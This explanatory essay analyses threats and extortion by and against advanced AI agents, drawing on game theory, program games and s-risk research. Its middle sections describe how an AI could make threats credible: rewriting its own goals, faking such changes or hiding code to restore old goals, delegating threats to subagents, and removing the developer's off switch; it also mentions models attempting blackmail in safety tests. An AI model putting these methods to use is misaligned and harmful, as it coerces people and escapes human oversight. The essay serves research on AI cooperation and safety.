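# Threats and extortion between advanced AI agents

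## What a threat is and when it works

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the target, at some loss to the speaker, unless the target meets a demand. Kidnappers, trade unions, litigants and nuclear powers all make threats, and economists have studied the logic of them since the 1950s. The same logic applies to an AI system that negotiates, controls resources and can bind itself to a course of action. Such a system could threaten other AI systems or people, or be threatened by them. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, includes extortion among the possible catastrophic failures of cooperation between advanced AI systems. Carrying out a threat is wasteful, as war is, because both sides end up worse off than if nobody had made a threat. The target suffers the harm, while the threatener uses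 up resources to inflict it and may face retaliation or prosecution.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay about threats as a source of s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), gives a small example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about how much money they end up with. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. What Bob should do depends on whether he should believe her, which is not obvious.

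### Threats, offers and the baseline

Alice is attempting extortion, because she is using a threat to obtain something she would not otherwise get. Deterrence uses a threat to keep the target from doing something, as when a state announces that it will retaliate if its neighbour invades. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, classed both as coercion, since in either case one party steers another's choice by threatening. The two can differ greatly in their morality, but both involve the same problem of getting the target to believe the threat.

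Threats can be hard to distinguish from offers. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, both have the same logical form, in which the speaker will bring about some consequence if and only if the listener does some act. Telling them apart therefore requires a baseline, the situation against which "worse" and "better" are measured. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley says it, but it could be a life-saving offer from a drug company. The robber's victim would have kept both the money and the life if the robber had stayed at home, whereas the patient would have died without the company.

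Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay on coercion started the modern debate, used the normal or expected course of events, but recognised that "normal" is ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick chose whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. The university handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a different objection from Harry Frankfurt, that the expected course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a worse offer.

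For strategic purposes, a sensible baseline is what would have happened if the parties had never interacted. It gives the right answer for the merchant, without whom the customers would have no goods, and for Alice, without whom Bob would keep his $10,000. Using a baseline of this kind, the essay *extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion in terms of payoffs alone. The target's surrender must be the threatener's best outcome and must leave the target worse off than the baseline. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than never having threatened. A target who resists and suffers the threatened harm must also end up worse off than the baseline. This last condition separates Alice from a hard bargainer, who threatens only to walk away, which would return the other side to the baseline.

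People disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. The same problem arises when a photographer sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has of them. This is blackmail if he followed them around, but if they wandered into a shot of something else, perhaps he is charging a fee for a favour.

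Once Alice has made a threat, the payoffs don't distinguish extortion from a tough deal either. Bob would rather pay any amount below $10,000 than lose everything, and Alice would rather take any payment than spend $500 to press the button. Together they save $10,500 if she doesn't press it, and they can haggle over that sum just as a buyer and a seller haggle over the gains from a sale. So an agent that wants to refuse extortion but still accept tough deals has to know the baseline, which it can't work out from the payoffs alone.

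### The threat game

The game between Alice and Bob has up to three moves. Alice first chooses whether to threaten Bob. If she does, he either gives in or refuses. If he refuses, she either carries out the threat or backs down. If Bob gives in, he pays Alice $1,000. If she carries out the threat, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000. If she makes no threat, or backs down after he refuses, neither gains or loses money.

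A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that neither can do better by changing only their own. In one equilibrium of this game, the threat works. Alice's strategy is to threaten Bob and press the button if he refuses, and Bob's is to give in. Bob can't do better by refusing, because that would cost him $10,000 instead of $1,000. Alice can't do better either, because she already gets her best possible outcome.

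This equilibrium is suspect, though. It depends on Alice's plan to press the button if Bob refuses. She never has to carry out that plan, and if Bob did refuse, she would not want to, because pressing would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

Game theorists deal with this by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some point onward, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. We can find such an equilibrium here by working backwards from the end. If Bob refuses, Alice will back down. Bob can predict this, so he refuses, and Alice can predict his refusal, so she has nothing to gain by threatening. The threat should therefore be empty between rational agents who meet once and know each other's payoffs. The Effective Altruism Foundation likewise concludes in its agenda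 that, on this analysis, nobody ever carries out a threat because no threat is credible.

That argument doesn't depend on the size of the harm. The result would be the same if Alice's button destroyed ten million dollars, as long as pressing it left her even slightly worse off. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote that the distinctive feature of such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before or after the event. He does have an incentive to bind himself to carrying them out, because he gets what he wants by making the threat, not by fulfilling it.

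### What a believed threat is worth

Suppose Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat. Bob may still doubt that she will. If he thinks she will press the button with probability *q*, refusing costs him an average of 10,000*q* dollars, while paying costs him $1,000. Paying is cheaper if *q* is more than one in ten, so Alice doesn't need to be very convincing when the harm is ten times the demand. If she demanded $5,000, she would have to convince him that *q* was more than one half.

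Alice has an uncertainty of her own, because she does not know what sort of person Bob is. He may have sworn never to pay, or he may fail to see that she is serious. Let *r* be the probability that he refuses, and assume that she always presses the button when he does. She collects $1,000 with probability 1 − *r* and loses $500 with probability *r*, so the threat gains her money on average when

1000(1 − *r*) > 500*r*,

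that is, when *r* is below two thirds. She can afford to meet a good many stubborn Bobs.

If *r* = 0.3, Alice expects to gain 700 − 150 = $550. Bob expects to lose 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 10,000 = $3,700, of which $3,000 comes from executed threats (threats carried out because the target refused). Making the threat is still profitable for Alice, even though together they lose an average of $3,150, nearly six times her gain.

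While Alice keeps threatening, Bob's average loss is 1,000 + 9,000*r* dollars, so it rises as refusal becomes more common and approaches $7,000 as *r* approaches two thirds. Above two thirds, she loses money by threatening. If she knows this, she stops, and his loss falls to zero. A population of Bobs therefore does worst when it refuses often, but not quite often enough to deter her. Policies of refusal aim to raise the refusal rate above two thirds.

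Bob can also make Alice's threat less profitable by threatening back. *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes a version in which he has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, the effect is the same as if her button cost her $2,500 and him $11,000 (assuming he can go into debt). Alice now gains on average only when *r* is below two sevenths, or about 29%. At *r* = 0.3 she expects to lose $50, so she is better off leaving Bob alone. But pressing his button would cost Bob money too, so once Alice has pressed hers, he has no more reason to press his than she had to press hers. A counterthreat therefore has to be credible, just as a threat does.

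### Reputation, commitment and a taste for punishing

Threats do work on people, so the one-shot analysis must be missing something. A threat can be credible if the threatener has a reputation to protect, has made a binding commitment, or wants to punish for its own sake.

Reputation matters when there will be other threats. If Alice expects to meet twenty more people like Bob, it can be worth spending $500 to carry out her threat against the first who refuses, because the next nineteen will have heard about it. Schelling observed that the later target can be the same person, whom the threatener punishes to teach him a lesson. He also saw that a threatener who would otherwise have no later threats to make can create them by dividing one large threat into a series of small ones. If Alice could press her button in ten steps, each destroying $1,000 of Bob's money for $50 of hers, one or two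 presses would show him that she means it and leave most of his money to bargain over. Bob's reputation matters too, because if he pays, others may threaten him as well, so giving in can cost him well over $1,000.

A commitment is a step that removes an agent's later options, or makes them less attractive, so that it will act as announced. This was Schelling's central idea, which he summed up in the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. He will now not go above $16,000, so the seller must accept that price or lose the sale.

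Alice could do likewise. Say she deposits $2,000 with a third party, who keeps the money if Bob refuses and she then fails to press the button. After a refusal, backing down costs her $2,000 and pressing costs her $500, so she presses. Bob foresees this and pays. The threat is now subgame perfect, because Alice has changed the last move of the game. The arrangement has a weak spot, which Schelling also noticed. Bob can go to the third party and offer a modest sum for Alice's release. And if Bob has already refused, Alice herself would love to get out of the deal, since the threat has failed and only the commitment is left to push her into spending the $500. (An AI might have ways of tying its own hands that are harder to undo than a bet.)

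The remaining route is to want to punish. If Alice would pay more than $500 for the satisfaction of ruining someone who defied her, pressing the button is no longer a sacrifice, and anyone reasoning backward will expect her to press it even without a contract. Evidence that people have such tastes comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people typically reject splits they find unfair. The Effective Altruism Foundation treats such a rejection as equivalent to carrying out a threat in the one-shot game, and it raises the possibility that AI systems could pick up similar habits from training alongside other agents. It also notes that this is harder for AIs because they lack the credible signs of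 anger that evolution gave humans. Schelling thought one could try to feign vengefulness, though this option is probably most open to people who really are vengeful.

Ellsberg used a different classification. His threatener could bind himself irrevocably, put up forfeits, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational (or, as with Hitler, be irrational). Binding and forfeits are both commitments, and the irrational threatener is similar to the vengeful one. Making the victim unsure is a separate method, which changes Bob's estimate of Alice's incentives without changing the incentives themselves. Since Bob pays if he thinks the chance that Alice will carry out the threat is above one in ten, she may need to create only a little doubt.

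### When both sides can commit

Bob can bind himself in all the ways Alice can. If, before she commits to a threat, he visibly makes it impossible for himself to pay, the threat can only bring about the loss she hoped to use as leverage, so she has reason not to make it. This works only if Bob acts first. As Schelling put it, it does no good to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat the sender is already committed to.

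Thomas Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone hears everyone else at once, whoever says them first wins. But if people bargain by letter, a commitment takes effect when the letter is signed, and the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both sides can then commit to incompatible positions before either letter arrives, which makes a deal impossible even though both wanted one.

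Game theorists model this kind of clash as Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Each does best by driving on if the other swerves and by swerving if the other drives on. Suppose that two agents claim the same $1,000. If both yield, they split it. If only one insists, it takes all the money. If both insist, each loses $4,500. There are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one in which it insists. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent independently insists with probability one tenth, so both insist one time in a hundred. Insisting and yielding then both bring in $450 on average, so neither agent has a reason to change.

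The players can also crash because they are aiming for different equilibria, each expecting the other to yield. This can happen far more often than one time in a hundred. A driver can rule out swerving by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it out the window in full view of the other driver. This works very well unless the other driver has just done the same. The Effective Altruism Foundation worries that AI agents, or the people overseeing them, will see the same advantage in committing early to carry out threats. An agent that can watch its rival may notice a commitment in time to give way, but being watched also gives the rival more reason to commit.

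One way to reduce the danger is to make a commitment that depends on what the other side has *committed to*, which is a conditional commitment in the strict sense. Alice's threat was conditional on what Bob does. So is the combination of threat and promise that Schelling showed some bargains need, in which the speaker is bound to punish one choice and reward the other. Under a strict conditional commitment, an agent could bind itself to insist on the whole $1,000 only if its counterpart has not committed to a particular split. If both agents commit in this way to the same split, neither has to insist on the whole sum, but if they have different splits in mind, they are back in Chicken.

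Program games are the extreme case of this idea. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts, so a strategy can depend on the whole of the other strategy. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced them in 2004, and the Effective Altruism Foundation presents his construction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program compares the other program's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and even the best reply, which is to defect as well, leaves that player worse off than mutual cooperation. Neither player has a reason to switch, so two self-interested players cooperate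 in a single encounter, which they would not do in the ordinary game.

The program is brittle, because it defects if the other program's source code differs from its own by even one character. An agent's actions also may not match its program's output. For example, a robot's program may output "cooperate" while the robot's arm presses the button for defecting.

The Alice and Bob game suggests that agents who can read each other this well can still have a use for threats. Suppose that Alice's program presses the button against any program that would refuse to pay, and Bob's program pays when it reads this. Alice takes $1,000, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. Now suppose that Bob's program refuses no matter what it reads, and Alice's program makes no threat when it reads that. Bob keeps everything, and again neither player gains by switching. Full transparency is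 compatible with both outcomes. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether better mutual prediction helps the threatener or the target.

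## How an AI could make its threats believable

An AI that wants others to believe its threats has to bind itself to carrying them out and show its targets that it has done so. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect developers to build AI systems that can make binding commitments, mostly for peaceful reasons. For example, an AI could commit to erasing private information after using it, which people can't do because they can't forget at will. But the same abilities would also help an AI extort others.

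The target also has to believe that paying will help. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the data after payment. Alice's promise not to press the button is easier to believe than the hacker's promise, because pressing it after Bob has paid would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. But she could still make the same demand again next week.

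### Changing its own goals

Suppose that Alice is an AI system that can rewrite its own goals. She gives herself a dislike of backing down that is as strong as her dislike of losing $2,000. If Bob refuses, she now prefers pressing the button, which costs her only $500. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested something like this in 2008: an AI might add a taste for costly revenge to its goals and then reveal it to an opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extended the idea to promises, bargaining and blackmail. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

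An AI that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it leads to, so it should normally keep the goal it has. But changing her goals can serve Alice's old ones, because just planning to press the button would not convince Bob. He responds to what he thinks she will want after he refuses, and as long as her goals favour backing down, he has no reason to take her plan seriously.

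Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an AI would usually want to make such a change. It must expect the change to advance its *old* goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals as they were, because it would have little to gain from influencing how others treat it.

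In one respect, changing her goals would commit Alice better than leaving a deposit with a third party. If Bob refused her demand, she would be glad to be released from the deposit, but she wouldn't want to be released from her new goals. Bob would have to offer her more than $1,500 not to carry out the threat, which is more than she originally demanded.

Judged by her old goals, however, Alice would do even better by fooling Bob into thinking she had changed. She would collect the same payments and save $500 whenever someone refused. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might not last. Alice could hide code that restores her old goals later, and the changed Alice, who would not want them back, might have to spend resources searching herself for it. Anyone who suspects such code exists has less reason to believe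 in the change.

Targets can use the same method. An AI could give itself a strong dislike of yielding to blackmail, and blackmailers who believed this would probably not threaten it. But someone would have to write a definition of blackmail into code, which raises the baseline problem again. Miller and colleagues ask how that definition would exclude a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

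### Handing the threat to a simpler agent

Bob may find it hard to check the goals of a large, complicated system. Alice could build a small program, give it control of the button, and instruct it to press at noon on Friday unless $1,000 has reached a certain account. Bob could read the program in a minute. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents could themselves serve as commitment devices and act on much more complex conditions. A capable subagent might be able to judge whether Bob is stalling or has partly complied, but the more judgement it has, the less Bob learns from reading its instructions.

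A simple program also can't handle exceptions. If the bank's computers are down on Friday, Bob loses $10,000 even though he tried to pay, and Alice loses $500 and doesn't get paid. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, carried the same kind of risk on a much larger scale. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the leadership, and Hammond and colleagues describe it as largely irrevocable once triggered.

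Bob can't tell from the subagent's instructions whether Alice has kept a way to stop it. She might have a second switch, or another subagent that will cut the wire at 11:59. The same doubt applies to a successor that an AI trains to carry on its policies, because anyone who can retrain the successor can make it drop those policies.

### What Bob can learn by inspecting Alice

Alice could also show Bob her own code. Program games assume that this works perfectly, and the program from the previous section that cooperates only with exact copies of itself just has to compare two texts. Later researchers designed programs that look for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate, and defect if they don't find one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) re-derived the main result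 about these programs and checked it by computer. Two of them cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, and no opponent can exploit them. So in theory one program can respond to what another will do, however the other is written.

A language model's behaviour, by contrast, depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody has a general method for working out from them how the model would act after a refusal. Bob could have a complete copy of Alice's weights and still not know whether she would press the button. The weights could also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Hammond and colleagues cite research on encrypted backdoors that are undetectable even with full access to a model's internals. The Effective Altruism Foundation worries that if AI systems are becoming harder for their overseers to understand, they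 may want to make commitments early, while someone can still verify them.

Bob would learn more from a copy that he can run. He could refuse its demands a thousand times and count how often it presses a simulated button. If it did so 300 times, he would estimate a probability of about 0.3 that the original would carry out its threat, well above the 0.1 at which giving in becomes better for him than refusing. This works only if the copy behaves in his tests as the original would with a real button.

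Duclaux and colleagues analysed this difficulty with a mathematical model in which each program receives only partial information about the other. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always swap its program for one that takes whatever action the player wants but looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players can do this, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game (leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise), so the inspection achieves nothing. Their example is testing a program from the outside, since the program can behave in any way on inputs that the tests left out. A model that can detect when it is being tested poses the same problem.

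Their theorem is about games in which both sides move at once, so it applies to Alice's threat only by analogy, but the same reasoning holds. If she could swap in a program that backs down without Bob seeing a difference, what he sees gives him no reason to fear her. In their computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation sustainable in equilibrium. Threats would probably also become gradually more credible as transparency increased, and at these stakes Alice needs only a little credibility.

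### From the program to the button

Suppose Bob has read Alice's program and understands it completely. He still doesn't know whether she is running it, or whether its output controls the button.

Hammond and colleagues warn that people who deploy AI agents may claim to run one agent while running another, and they list cryptographic methods that could help. A "proof of learning" is evidence that a model came from a particular training process, and a "proof of inference" is evidence that a particular output came from a particular model. Alice could use a proof of inference to show that her threat came from the model Bob examined. However, the proof would not show what that model will do if he refuses, or whether it will still be in charge then.

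Tamper-resistant hardware could fill some of this gap. A chip can be built to run only one program and to sign a statement identifying it. If only that chip can trigger the button, Bob can trace how the code leads to the act. But he must trust the manufacturer and be sure that nobody has cut the wire between the chip and the button or added another. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls such problems "credibility gaps" and suggests that research on physical zero-knowledge proofs, which prove something about a physical object while revealing nothing else about it, may help to close them.

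A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single party can alter or stop it. Alice could place her $2,000 deposit in one that destroys the money if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. This replaces a third party whom Bob could bribe, but the contract has no access to anything outside the ledger, so someone still has to report whether she pressed the button, and Bob can bribe that person. Smart contracts suit purely digital threats much better. If Alice had already got hold of $10,000 of Bob's digital currency, the contract could destroy it without anyone having to report anything.

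### Reputation over repeated dealings

An AI could also make its threats believable through a reputation for carrying them out. This requires none of the mechanisms above, and the AI might need to carry out only a few threats to establish it. Many copies of the same system can deal with many people at once, so if one copy carries out a threat, that is evidence that the others would too. Alice's $500 could then make her threats credible in thousands of other negotiations.

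An AI agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats only if people can tell which agent they are dealing with. Hammond and colleagues favour giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations for being trustworthy. They accept that an agent could use its identifier to become known for carrying out threats instead, but think this may often be less viable than building trust, because the agent has to spend resources on each threat it carries out and then escape punishment.

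A reputation is also less useful if the agent can change. When a developer retrains a model, its record may no longer predict what it will do. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about AIs that can change their own goals. Such an AI has less to lose by breaking its word, since it can restore trust by visibly modifying itself to be honest from then on. Others will therefore rely less on its concern for its reputation to keep it honest. They may even hold it against the AI if it *doesn't* modify itself. Suppose that before a business negotiation you could cast a spell, at some cost, that everyone knew would force you to tell the truth. If you chose not to, people would trust you less than if the spell had never existed. Similarly, an AI that makes threats but doesn't change its goals might seem to be bluffing.

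### The off switch

So far we have assumed that nobody controls Alice. But today's AI systems have developers who can switch them off or retrain them, which makes it hard for the systems to commit to anything.

Suppose Alice is certain to press the button unless her developer stops her. Once Bob has refused, the developer has as little reason to let the threat go ahead as Alice had originally, and might also face a lawsuit. If Bob thinks there is a 95% chance that the developer will step in, refusing costs him $500 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demand, so he refuses. At 80%, refusing costs him $2,000 on average, so he pays. He refuses only if he thinks the chance is above 90%, and that threshold would be higher if the harm were larger relative to the demand.

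Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to delegate to AI agents. Anyone who wants to make threats through an AI therefore has a reason to remove the off switch. An extortionist and a government that wants to deter an attack have the same incentive, and it may grow if rivals are also hurrying to commit. Without an off switch, nobody can correct a mistake, such as a false alarm in an early-warning system.

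A human who can override an automated system won't necessarily do so. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. An adversary who knew about this might think a human was far less than 90% likely to intervene.

Hammond and colleagues recommend that people keep control in high-stakes settings, and cite existing efforts to keep AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A human override that outsiders can see and that people actually use also makes extortion less profitable. But it makes an AI's promises less credible as well as its threats, so developers who want their systems to make binding deals will be tempted to weaken it.

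### When the target is the better predictor

*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that an AI able to predict other agents very well would be a good target for threats.

Suppose Bob is an advanced AI who can perfectly predict the behaviour of Alice, a human who has no idea what goes on inside him. Alice commits to pressing the button unless he pays. Bob can tell that she means it, without her having to prove it, and he would rather pay $1,000 than lose $10,000. He could commit to never paying, but that wouldn't deter her, because she can't see his commitment. Only her commitment influences the other's choice, so it is as if she had moved first.

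The argument assumes that Alice can commit to carrying out her threat. If Bob predicts people perfectly, he also knows when they are bluffing, and most people would probably not spend $500 to ruin someone after the threat had failed. So his skill helps only those threateners who would carry out their threats.

Alice also has to expect that Bob will pay. She can't see how he will decide, but she may know how AIs like him usually respond, and if more than two thirds of them refuse, she loses money on average by threatening. If Bob foresees that she is about to commit, he can first move his money into an account he can't make payments from and show her the paperwork, so he doesn't have to rely on commitments hidden in his code.

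Bob might also choose a policy in advance and stick to it whatever he later learns about Alice. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. Such an agent might ignore evidence that a threat is credible. The essay leaves open whether commitment tricks work against such agents. If Alice can't tell that Bob is one, she may commit anyway, and then he loses $10,000 and she loses $500. So better prediction clearly isn't enough to protect a target, though it is hard to say whether it makes the target worse off overall.

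### Can AI agents read each other's programs?

In an early tournament, held in 2013, programs received each other's source code before playing against each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so thoroughly that the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when comments were removed and revealing names replaced, and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that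 used randomness were harder to predict. Several generations of models have come out since, and current models can probably do better.

An 88% accurate model of Alice's program would be enough for her threat to work on Bob. Suppose the threatened harm is ten times the demand, so Bob should pay if the chance that the program will press the button is above 10%. Suppose also that his model is equally accurate whether the program will press or back down. If Bob initially puts the chance of pressing at 2% and the model predicts that the program will press, the chance rises to 13%, and he should pay. If he starts at 50% and the model predicts that it will back down, the chance falls only to 12%, and he should still pay. With harm this large relative to the demand, even a fairly accurate model often can't reassure the target enough to refuse.

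This calculation relies on conditions that favor the models, though. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested predictions about how programs treat a friendly opponent, whereas a threat's credibility depends on what the threatener does after a refusal. The programmers also had not written their strategies to mislead a reader.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and between stages the agents could study the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which harms that player. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

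The agents clearly responded to each other. After the first stage, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of cases. Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote programs designed to mislead, and they did not do substantially better than their opponents. However, most of the adaptation took place between stages, and the programs themselves examined the opponent's code mainly in the first stage. A program game requires programs to examine each other's code when they act, because an agent can always replace the program it showed last time.

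Glass wrote nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player can read another's strategy before either splitting a sum equally with that player or keeping everything. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the first player's strategy to the second's for every pairing. Strategies that shared only with certain kinds of player took the top seven places. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always kept everything came last because only the strategy that always shared gave it anything. The payoffs helped the cooperative strategies somewhat, since with a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one.

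So a current model can apply a policy that depends on someone else's policy, as a conditional threat requires. But no player in this game can hurt another at a loss to itself. And since the judge carries out the same document that the other players read, no player can say one thing and do another. The tournament's rules therefore guarantee the link between a stated strategy and an act, which is the hardest part for Alice to establish. Glass also notes that a model sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy as an exploitative one. A threatening agent that made a similar error could punish someone who was going to pay.

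### Which threats would be credible now

An AI hardly needs to commit to anything to make a threat credible if the threat is quick and easy to carry out. An agent with access to an email account could send a damaging message in seconds, and models have attempted this kind of blackmail in safety tests. The target only has to think that the agent might well send the message before anyone stops it. An AI's threat can also be credible because its owner backs it, but then the target is judging the owner's credibility rather than the AI's.

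Threats are harder to make believable when carrying them out would be slow or would leave the threatener worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that if the harm lies far in the future, the threatener can't prove its resolve by inflicting part of it now. For an AI to make such a threat credible on its own, the target would need good evidence of how the model behaves after a real refusal. The target would also need to know that the same model will still be running and in control of the means of harm when the time comes, and that the developer won't interfere. Most of this requires advances in interpretability and verification that may take years, but an owner can decide to remove the developer's override without any new research.

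## The case that altruistic values would be targets

So far Bob has cared only about his own money, so the worst Alice can threaten him with is the loss of $10,000. Suppose instead that he cares about suffering wherever it happens. Alice can now hurt him by making someone else suffer, without touching anything he owns.

Several people who work on s-risks, including Tobias Baumann and Jesse Clifton, think threats against altruistic values are one of the likelier ways for the future to go terribly wrong. Clifton wrote the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where he worked, has stated that such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, whether they come from powerful AI agents or from people using AI. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls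 s-risks of this kind "agential" because someone causes the suffering deliberately. Other s-risks would be side effects or would occur without anyone's involvement.

### Why concern for others creates exposure

Kidnappers already exploit concern for others by demanding ransom from people who love the hostage, but they have to catch a particular person. An agent that cares about all suffering can be threatened with harm to any victim, so the threatener can pick the ones who are easiest to hurt. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without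 her.

Alice gives up little by hurting animals if she doesn't care about them. She can do it on her own land with her own money, so she doesn't have to get past Bob's locks. She could also threaten to withhold something he values, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threatening harm generally gives her more leverage for the same personal sacrifice.

If digital minds (programs that have experiences) are possible, they would make all this much easier. Alice could copy one like any other file and run as many copies as her computers allowed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes s-risks as potentially involving trillions of sentient beings.

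Suppose it costs Alice $1 to run one suffering mind for a day, and Bob would give up $20 to prevent it. For $500 she can run 500 of them for a day, which is as bad for him as losing $10,000, so the payoffs are the same as in the original game. But the harm can now exceed the value of everything he owns. For $1,500 she can do harm that he considers as bad as losing $30,000. The altruistic Bob might hand over all his money to prevent this, which a Bob who cared only about money would never do.

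If Bob pays, Alice gets richer and none of these minds suffer. They suffer if Alice carries out her threat, which she might do because she misjudged Bob or because they had both locked in incompatible demands. Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargains could grow massively as the parties become more capable. If each threat involves a billion minds and 1% of targets refuse, an average of ten million minds suffer per threat, though neither side wanted that.

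Altruists could lose heavily even if every target gave in to threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

### The threat ratio

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses three ratios to judge whether extortion is likely to work. He measures gains and losses from the outcome in which nothing happens. For the original Alice and Bob, the ratios are:

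- *r*₁ = Alice's gain if Bob pays ÷ her loss if she carries out the threat = 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2
- *r*₂ = Bob's loss if he pays ÷ the further loss if she carries out the threat instead = 1,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.11
- *t*, the threat ratio = Bob's loss if she carries out the threat ÷ her own loss = 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20

Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1. He thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to make it infeasible. For example, a nuclear power in the Cold War could do its rival enormous harm, but demanding money under threat of a nuclear strike would have made little sense, because retaliation made *r*₁ tiny.

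The ratios change with the details of the example:

| Version of the example | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| The button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| The button costs Alice $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Alice demands only $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Bob is sure to retaliate, at a cost of $2,000 to her and $1,000 to himself | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

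If Alice demands $10, Bob would gladly pay it to be safe, but she would be risking $500 to get it. If she demands $9,000, she could gain a lot, but Bob would lose nearly as much by paying as by refusing.

These ratios also give the two thresholds from the threat game. The refusal rate below which Alice profits, two thirds in the game, is *r*₁/(1 + *r*₁). The chance above which Bob should pay, one in ten in the game, is *r*₂/(1 + *r*₂). When *r*₁ and *r*₂ equal 1, both thresholds are one half, which has no special significance, so Baumann's cut-offs are only rough guides. A threat with an *r*₁ of 0.5 is still profitable if fewer than a third of targets refuse.

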